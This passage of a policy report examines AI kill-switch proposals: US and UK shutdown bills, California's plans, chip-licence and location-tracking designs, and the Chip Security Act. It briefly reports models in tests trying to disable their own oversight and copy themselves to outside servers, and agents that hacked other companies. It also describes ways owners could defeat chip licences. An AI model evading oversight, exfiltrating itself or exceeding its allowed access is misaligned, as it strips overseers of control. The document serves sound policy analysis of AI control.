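Lieu complains that in June Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". Even if his bill had been law, officials with the same evidence would probably have used the same instrument, because the draft does not change Commerce's export powers. People who think the June order was an overreaction may count that in the bill's favour, at least with respect to the new power.

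Congress could easily close the Hugging Face gap by exempting testing only if it stays inside its controlled environment, and by extending the Act to models that companies use internally. CISA might be able to do part of this itself, since Roll Call reports that the agency would write rules on which incidents count. But in the July draft, its power to revise definitions covers only companies and technology. Covering jailbreaks would be harder because Congress would need a standard for how dangerous a weakness has to be, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on one in June.

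### The sponsors' case, and the bill's prospects

The requirement to have a working switch doesn't depend on these arguments about incidents. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut their systems down. Anthropic showed in June that it could take two models offline within hours, but no law required it to have that ability.

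Lieu's main argument is that AI agents pursue tasks without common sense. If he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and the price has gone up to $5, his son will come home without milk rather than rob a bank for the extra dollar. Lieu expects an AI agent to be less restrained, and he thinks OpenAI's agent was only trying to complete its assignment. On this view, a system can be dangerous without malice, so training it to be well-intentioned isn't enough, and companies also need a way to stop it.

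He adds that society already expects dangerous machines such as subways, power grids and jet skis to have an off switch, and that federal agencies remove contaminated food and defective cars from the market. These comparisons support different parts of the bill. The rider controls a jet ski's switch, and the bill's technical requirement similarly leaves the switch with the company. Product recalls are closer to the emergency power, but a recall usually concerns a defect that investigators can examine, and a model's "intention" will be much harder to establish.

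Supporters also say the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. If so, companies already have a commercial reason to build switches, and the law matters mainly for those that would skimp on them. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As Lieu's office describes it, the poll shows support for making companies keep a switch, but not for having the Secretary of Homeland Security use it.

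Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, backs the bill but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Hamza Chaudhry, who also endorsed it, pointed out that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those results are a reasonable argument for having a switch before something similar happens in the real world, although the bill would not count the tests as incidents.

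In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he still hoped to pass it in the session between the election and the new Congress. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. If it goes no further before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate has already blocked Senator Kennedy's rival bill.

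Lieu will be better placed to advance AI legislation next year, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and he expects their control of the House to bring more votes on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. At an event on 1 December, Lieu said Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, since specific requirements could soon need revisiting. The kill switch bill already takes this approach with its annual updates.

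### Britain's plan for data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment with help from ControlAI that would put the switch somewhere else. He tabled it as new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of important computer networks. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

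NC12 would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State, a government minister, shut down a data centre or an AI system available from one. Under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

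The regulations would also have to make data centre operators prepare for a shutdown. Any site that trains or runs AI would need the equipment to carry one out and a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions. Operators would hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive an instruction and follow it safely. After a real shutdown, they could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. This is the most practical part of NC12, because in an emergency officials would need to know whom to call, and operators would need to know that the call was genuine.

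Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit the offence, the regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister appointed, close the premises and turn off the systems. Lieu and Moran's bill relies on the company to act, and on fines or a lawsuit if it doesn't, with no provision for physical intervention like this.

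NC12 compensates for this with more scrutiny in some places. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. An operator whose premises the government had closed could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The American draft does not offer this right. NC12 explicitly provides it only for these enforcement measures, so an operator who obeyed the original instruction would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

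The British test also covers different emergencies. It includes attacks in which a person uses AI as a weapon, which the American definition of losing control largely leaves out. It sets no minimum training cost or company revenue, so a small model could qualify if it caused enough danger. However, the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a test, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, could therefore be excluded here too. The Fable 5 jailbreak would not have qualified without evidence that someone had compromised a network.

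Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the comment and suggests that NC12 could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The definition would have little legal effect. It appears in a list of topics for a report that ministers would have to give Parliament every six months, and the shutdown power depends instead on damage to networks, which officials are more likely to be able to recognise than superintelligence. The power would also cover only data centres in Britain, which is a serious limit because a model can run abroad.

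### California returns to an idea it vetoed

In 2024, two years before Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch requirement, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms and required them to be able to shut down their largest models. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so companies that had released their weights would not have had to shut down copies held by others. Technology companies campaigned hard against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, though he called it "well-intentioned", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

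SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 computing operations. Because the threshold counts the whole company's revenue, SB 53 avoids the American bill's problem with newly released models.

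After the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave officials until 16 November to advise on several changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and an outside organisation that would continually check that it works. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes this as reviving part of the bill he had vetoed. The order only asked for advice, and *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that it did not require a shutoff.

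The advice, published on 18 November, went further than SB 1047's requirement for a switch. It recommended that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The officials also want a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

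A California shutdown order could affect users well beyond the state. According to Newsom's September order, 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based in California, and a company that switches off its model centrally may do so for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The legislature would still have to decide which official could issue a shutdown order and on what evidence.

Outside verification improves on Lieu and Moran's draft because an independent organisation would check the switch before anyone needed it. It will take time to arrange, because California has only just created its system for certifying these organisations, and the responsible agency has until May 2027 to publish the application criteria.

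Congress could also limit what states can require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's summary of the barred areas does not mention shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the audits meant to ensure that the switch works. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of planned changes that would keep any state laws more protective than the federal rules, which is also Lieu's position. The sponsors had not released matching bill text by the end of the month.

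## How would an off switch inside an AI chip work?

Lieu and Moran's bill relies on a company obeying an order, and Britain's NC12 relies on officials knowing which data centre to close. A switch inside the AI chip is meant to work without either. Most designs use a chip licence, a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working at full speed.

Chips on sale today already contain many of the necessary parts, which manufacturers added for other reasons. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of the field, rated built-in off switches second-lowest on a four-grade scale of readiness, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

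### The parts

The design starts with a secret number, called a private key, that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, which means attaching a code that can't be computed without the key. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data centre chip, already has private keys fused into it.

When the chip powers up, secure boot checks the firmware, the low-level code that operates the chip, and lets it start only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot alone wouldn't protect a licensing system, because an owner could load older firmware that has a genuine signature but no licence check. The chip therefore also needs rollback protection, a counter that can only go up. After an update raises the counter, the chip rejects any firmware with a lower version number.

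With remote attestation, a chip proves to someone elsewhere what it is and what software it runs. It collects facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its private key. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the technique to software that scores grant applications, the evidence depends on the quality of the protected hardware, an up-to-date record of what the approved software looks like, and trust in the manufacturer. Google already uses such checks to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Location verification, which some lawmakers want to require, works only if the owner can't copy the chip's private key to a second chip and have that chip answer from somewhere else.

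Attestation only reports, so the chip also needs a protected circuit that can slow or halt computation. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, divided this job into a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that acts when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists things the meter could count, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moving to and from memory. The throttle could restrict just one of these or everything at once.

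Many chips already keep such counts for debugging, but an owner can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates them as the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

### A licence from issue to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a deliberately minimal version. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run for. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

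The process has four steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with whatever else the regulator wants to know, such as the chip's location and purpose. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its own private key and returns it.
2. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense (it can't be negative, for example). It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware and so has the protection of secure boot.
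3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The researchers call this offline licensing because none of it requires an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could apply for licences by email and carry them in on a storage device.

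Recording the licence number securely is difficult. If the chip keeps the record in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory, use a licence, restore the copy and reuse the licence. Petrie suggests microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can reset. A current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Weekly licences would use 260 fuses over five years at one fuse per licence, so a shortage could force the regulator to issue longer-lasting licences than it would like.

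Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number and send it to the regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that number. An old licence then fails because it was signed for an earlier number, and the chip doesn't need a permanent record. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses this method, with numbers so large that a repeat is practically impossible. The disadvantage is that the regulator can't issue licences in advance, and somebody has to carry messages out of the data centre as well as in.

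Researchers disagree about how severe expiry should be. Petrie's chip stops completely, while Kulp and colleagues at RAND would let an expired chip run at 1% of its normal performance, which might be enough to diagnose a fault or recover some data. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that no authority could take away. The list might cover small groups of chips, or particular programs that officials had approved as safe. This would limit the issuer's power over owners, but the designers would have to get the list right the first time, since nobody could reliably force owners to install a corrected version.

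Petrie thinks the chip manufacturer's servers could deliver licences, but the manufacturer shouldn't decide who gets one, because it would want to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Whoever holds the signing key ultimately has control. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model for governing AI agents that borrows from offline licensing, treats the key holder as the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group that must sign together.

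### Why not just send a stop command?

A manufacturer could instead build a chip that shuts down when it receives a signed message from the government. This would be faster than waiting for a licence to expire, and lawful chips would keep running if the government's computers failed.

The chip's owner controls every cable leading to it and can block a shutdown message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* reaches the same conclusion by considering chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place, as smuggled chips might well be.

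A government could use both network commands and licences. A cooperative data centre could obey a command within minutes, and licences would eventually stop the chips of an operator that ignored it. The case for licences therefore depends on how many chips are held by operators who would ignore a command. An ordinary legal order would be quicker for the big American cloud providers.

### What seven-day licences would mean in practice

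Suppose a company runs 70,000 chips on seven-day licences, each renewed just as it expires. The expiry dates are spread evenly, so 10,000 licences come up for renewal each day. If the regulator refuses all further renewals, 10,000 chips stop each day, and all of them have stopped after a week. A chip keeps running for 3.5 days on average after the refusal.

Now suppose the company has done nothing wrong, but the issuer's system fails for two days. Chips whose licences expire in that time can't renew them, so 20,000 of the 70,000 have stopped by the end. They have been idle for an average of one day each, so the company loses a seventh of its computing over the two days, even if the issuer clears the backlog immediately.

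For any licence period, the average delay after a refusal is half the period. A failure stops a share of the chips equal to the length of the failure divided by the period, up to 100%.

| Licence period | Average time for a refusal to stop a chip | Time to stop every chip | Lawful chips stopped by a two-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | All |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2/7 (29%) |
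| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1/15 (7%) |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1/45 (2%) |

A daily licence is the only option in the table that comes close to an emergency stop, but half a day is still a long time to wait if an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers. By comparison, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving a letter. A daily licence would also let a two-day fault at one office shut down every licensed chip.

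Renewing early would make failures less harmful. If each chip gets a fresh seven-day licence when its old one has two days left, a two-day failure stops nothing, but refusing to renew a licence takes 4.5 days on average, and at least two, to stop a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also favours licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

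The table treats each chip separately, but a large model usually needs several chips at once. If a copy runs on eight chips with unrelated renewal dates, it loses its first chip after about 19 hours on average, compared with 3.5 days for a single chip. That helps a regulator trying to stop the model, at least until the operator regroups the chips that still work. It also makes an accidental failure worse, because two days without renewals would disrupt about 93% of these eight-chip groups. An operator would want all the chips in a group to renew together, which brings the figure back to 29%.

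An owner could also stockpile licences, because Petrie's count clock cycles rather than days, so unused ones remain valid after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attestation that the chips have used their earlier licences before it issues more. Licences that expire on a fixed date would avoid the problem, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

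### How much of each design exists

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed putting a dedicated security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS said that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features the module needed. But commercial versions of these features usually aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

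A month later, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) were much more cautious in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS was describing existing parts, while Sastry and colleagues were assessing what would happen if someone relied on them.

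The version proposed by Kulp and colleagues at RAND had a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain features of a processor. Intel's product is good evidence that a licence check can work inside an ordinary product. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept one for AI chips, because Intel withholds extras that the customer hasn't bought, whereas a government licence could disable nearly the whole chip after the sale.

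Petrie's 2024 design was meant to be quick to implement and needs only new firmware. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the required secure boot and rollback protection, but they don't show how much protected memory it has left for recording licences. Petrie also thought the job was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because those limits had to recognise a particular kind of work and a licence check doesn't. Petrie made these estimates from outside the industry, without access to the chips' internal designs. Only the manufacturer could carry out the plan, because secure boot rejects everyone else's firmware. Owners of chips already sold would also have to install the update.

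A 2025 proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, is far more ambitious. It would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", and everything going in or out would pass through that processor. It could check a licence or enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on how much computing goes into training one model. The designers want it to be open source so that rival governments could inspect it for backdoors. They also suggest making it install a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the update doesn't arrive. Withholding the update would then work as a slow off switch, with roughly the delays in the last row of the table.

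In a companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate how long deployment would take if manufacturers built the guarantee processor into new chips. Changing the leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work. If work had started in April 2025, when the paper was dated, the process would have lasted until the end of 2028 at the earliest, but the designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They therefore suggest adding the processor to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. This would be faster, but an attacker could detach the processor more easily.

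A few parts of this proposal have reached the prototype stage, though the two described here are not off switches. One device measures a chip's power use from the outside. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also mention a prototype that runs on existing hardware and lets an outsider test a model without seeing the model or showing its developer the test questions.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes many security blocks instead of a central guard. Each block checks its own licence and controls an operation that can be as simple as addition or sending data left or right. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. But a manufacturer would have to agree to scatter the blocks through its most valuable product, and a flaw in them could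 lock out legitimate users.

| Design | Where the licence check sits | When the licence runs out | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | A security module on the chip | The chip stops | Many of the parts, in commercial form |
| RAND, 2024 | The chip's own meters and throttle | The chip falls to 1% of its performance | A similar commercial feature from Intel |
| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware | The chip stops | A paper design; current chips may be able to run it |
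| Petrie and colleagues, 2025 | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | The chip stops or keeps only baseline uses | Prototypes of related functions |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025 | Thousands of blocks across the chip | The chip produces faults and becomes unusable | A paper design |

According to assessments from 2026, none of these designs is much closer to production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours combining them, with existing meters for domestic rules that companies are willing to follow and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements. It also warns that nobody has published figures on how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the related goal of keeping model weights secret achievable on current hardware, but accepts that most hardware can't yet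 support full governance from within the chip.

### The licence covers the chip, whatever it is running

A basic chip licence contains nothing about AI models. The meter counts clock cycles the same way whether the chip is running a rogue AI agent or computing a weather forecast.

If the US government had tried to stop Fable 5 this way in June, it would first have had to find out which chips were running the model. If Anthropic had wanted to resist, it could have loaded the model onto other chips with valid licences in the days before the first chips' licences expired. To prevent that, the government would have had to stop renewing licences for every chip Anthropic could use, including those it rents from cloud providers with thousands of other customers.

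For some purposes this doesn't matter. A government that wants to disable smuggled chips doesn't need to know what they are running, and one that wants to pause all large training runs in an emergency would want a switch that works regardless of what a chip is running. Petrie designed the 2024 licence for export controls and aimed for simple on-or-off control. The limitation matters when politicians point to chips as the way to switch off a dangerous model.

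*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests, as future work, a more selective licence that lets a chip run only particular model weights or approved programs. The guarantee processor could enforce a similar restriction, because it has access to the data going into the chip. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with a list.

A list of banned models would be easy to evade, since changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. A list of permitted models is much harder to evade, but every new model, and every small revision of an old one, would need official approval before it could run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues imagine authorities signing the most popular models as safe, so that most chips used only to run models would not need an operating licence. They acknowledge the risk that people may not discover what a model can do until long after its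 release. If the approval is irrevocable, as it would be under a baseline ruleset, the kill switch could not stop chips from running a model that the government later came to regard as dangerous.

The guarantee processor also can't detect how a chip's work fits into a larger system. Some AI systems consist of several separate networks, each handling certain kinds of input, and a chip running one of them might have no way to detect the others. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would address this partly with stricter limits and partly by having developers report their training runs to a regulator. The reporting requirement would bring back some of the reliance on companies that the hardware was supposed to avoid.

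### What the designers say about tampering

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but a chip licence has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they need to get around the licence. O'Gara and colleagues think the licence may therefore need unusually reliable protection, especially where evading it would bring a large commercial or military advantage.

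The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. CNAS distinguishes owners who would spend little and fear being caught, owners who would spend heavily but still want secrecy, and owners who don't care who finds out. If an owner fears discovery, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks that an inspector could find. An owner who doesn't care will tamper openly, so the chip has to disable itself before the tampering succeeds.

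The firmware design is the easiest both to deploy and to defeat. Petrie acknowledges that it is vulnerable to physical attacks, including interference with the signature check during secure boot. The argument for using it anyway is that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends firmware controls on similar grounds. It argues that they would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, even without perfect security, and it would keep ordinary export controls as well.

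The sealed enclosure is meant to resist tampering by governments. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the chip's secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The designers deliberately left out any way to trigger this remotely, which should reassure an owner who worries about a foreign government destroying a data centre. False alarms would still be expensive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

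*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead relies on having thousands of blocks on each chip. An attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks in the main design also hold only public keys, so they contain no secrets to steal. The idea is clever, but the evidence for it will remain theoretical until somebody manufactures such a chip and lets experts attack it. There is reason for caution, because researchers have repeatedly found ways into a similar technology, Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors that was supposed to keep out even the machine's owner.

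All of these protections also assume that nobody inserted a weakness while the chip was being designed or manufactured. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against this and recommended several layers of checks. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could bypass all the chip's defences, so most of the designers suggest requiring several parties to sign each licence.

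The designers' best defence of imperfect security is that an attacker needs a lot of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more, which makes sense if the worry is a secret project to train an advanced model. The defence is weaker if the model already exists, because someone who unlocked a few dozen chips would have little hope of training a leading model but might well be able to run a stolen copy.

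## Do laws for tracking AI chips create a kill switch?

Chip licences are still only a proposal, but the US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would use some of the same parts. It would require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad haven't ended up in countries such as China. A location check can't disable a chip, but the bill tells the Commerce Department to study tools that might, and it leaves room for the department to require them later. Critics read the bill as a path to remote disabling and some supporters say it bans kill switches outright, but the text is less clear than either side suggests.

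### What the Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored it in the Senate. Ted Lieu, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, was an original cosponsor, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The first version (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip.

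The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case gave the effort new urgency. In June Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

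The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The negotiators may have changed some details since June.

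The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is looser than the original. It covers exported chips meant for data centres, and it doesn't direct Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary names. The mechanism could be any of these:

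- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary trusts, that it can account for all the chips
- a location check that times a chip's replies to a trusted server
- anything else that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

So a chip could satisfy the law without any new code if an inspector had counted it. The choice between tracking and counting seems to have survived the negotiations. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring.

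Some people who want tighter control of AI chips think this is too weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives owners time to prepare. For example, an owner who had sold some chips to a smuggler might borrow replacements for the day of the count.

The duty to report diversion has also become weaker. Under the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, Commerce's final rule would include a duty to tell BIS, the department's export control bureau, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be or there are signs of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may" include one. Under either version of the duty, a failed check would be enough to trigger a report without proof of smuggling, after reasonable time to fix a fault. The Secretary could also keep a record of the location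 and current user of every exported chip.

### The clause about kill switches

Critics have more reason to worry about the bill's second stage. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary would assess possible improvements to the first mechanisms. The assessment would have to cover methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, including their cost, whether they would slow the chips or introduce new vulnerabilities, and how expensive they would be to defeat. If the Secretary considered an improvement appropriate, Commerce could require it on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment. The 2025 version would have required Commerce to do so.

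If the defence bill becomes law this month, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. Any improvements prompted by the first assessment could arrive as late as December 2030.

Preventing unauthorised use could mean a mild measure such as better passwords. But the surest way to stop an unauthorised owner from using a chip is to disable the chip, which is what a kill switch does.

The sponsors anticipated this objection. The June text says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

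That overstates the clause, which says Congress isn't ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch but doesn't forbid him to require one. A chipmaker could argue in court that Congress plainly meant to rule kill switches out, and a judge might agree. But Commerce could reply that Congress would have written a ban if it wanted one, and that the same list preserves all the department's other export powers. Secretary Lutnick read those powers broadly when he used them against Fable 5. Congress could settle the matter by barring the Secretary from requiring a kill switch.

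### How a chip shows where it is

Location verification by timing relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the reply in advance.

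Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance.

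Delaying a chip's reply can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. An owner in Shenzhen therefore can't make the chip appear to be in Singapore by slowing down or rerouting the reply. The owner would have to copy the chip's private key to a device in Singapore.

The closer the server is to the area being ruled out, the faster the reply must be. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is enough to show that a chip isn't in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. For a server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, the limit would be about 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long. Comparing results from several servers can narrow down the chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for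 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best.

A slow reply doesn't show that anyone has smuggled the chip, because the network may be congested. This is a good reason to allow time for repairs before anyone has to report a failed check, and a stronger reason not to let a failed check turn off a chip automatically.

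### What would turn tracking into a switch

The exchange gives the server an estimate of its distance from the chip but doesn't change the chip. The chip keeps running whether it is in Singapore or Shenzhen, even if its owner blocks the server's messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is therefore right that the software it describes can't disable anything.

To make a kill switch, the manufacturer would have to make the chip depend on a licence that the server renewed only if the chip passed a location check. A chip that passed one check in Malaysia then couldn't keep working indefinitely in China. Somebody would also need legal authority to refuse a renewal.

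Tracking would make a kill switch easier to build, because the private keys and servers would already be in use and Commerce might already have a list of owners. The manufacturer might then need only a firmware update like Petrie's, though an owner could still try to defeat it by tampering with the chip.

In 2025, before the Act's introduction, Foster planned legislation that would have required location checks and barred chips from starting up without proper authorisation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes the proposal as mandating "on-chip location verification and boot restrictions". The Act he now co-leads requires only location verification. But in November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).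 That bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells), and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

Critics who see tracking as a first step toward a kill switch can fairly point out that Foster, one of the Act's leaders, wants the next step too. He evidently thinks that step needs another law, though, which means Congress would debate it in public. Commerce's power to require improvements could lead to a kill switch less visibly, so opponents should probably watch that power more closely.

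Neither route would do much about a dangerous model running in an American data centre, because the Act is aimed at exported chips.

### Nvidia's objection, and Nvidia's tracking tool

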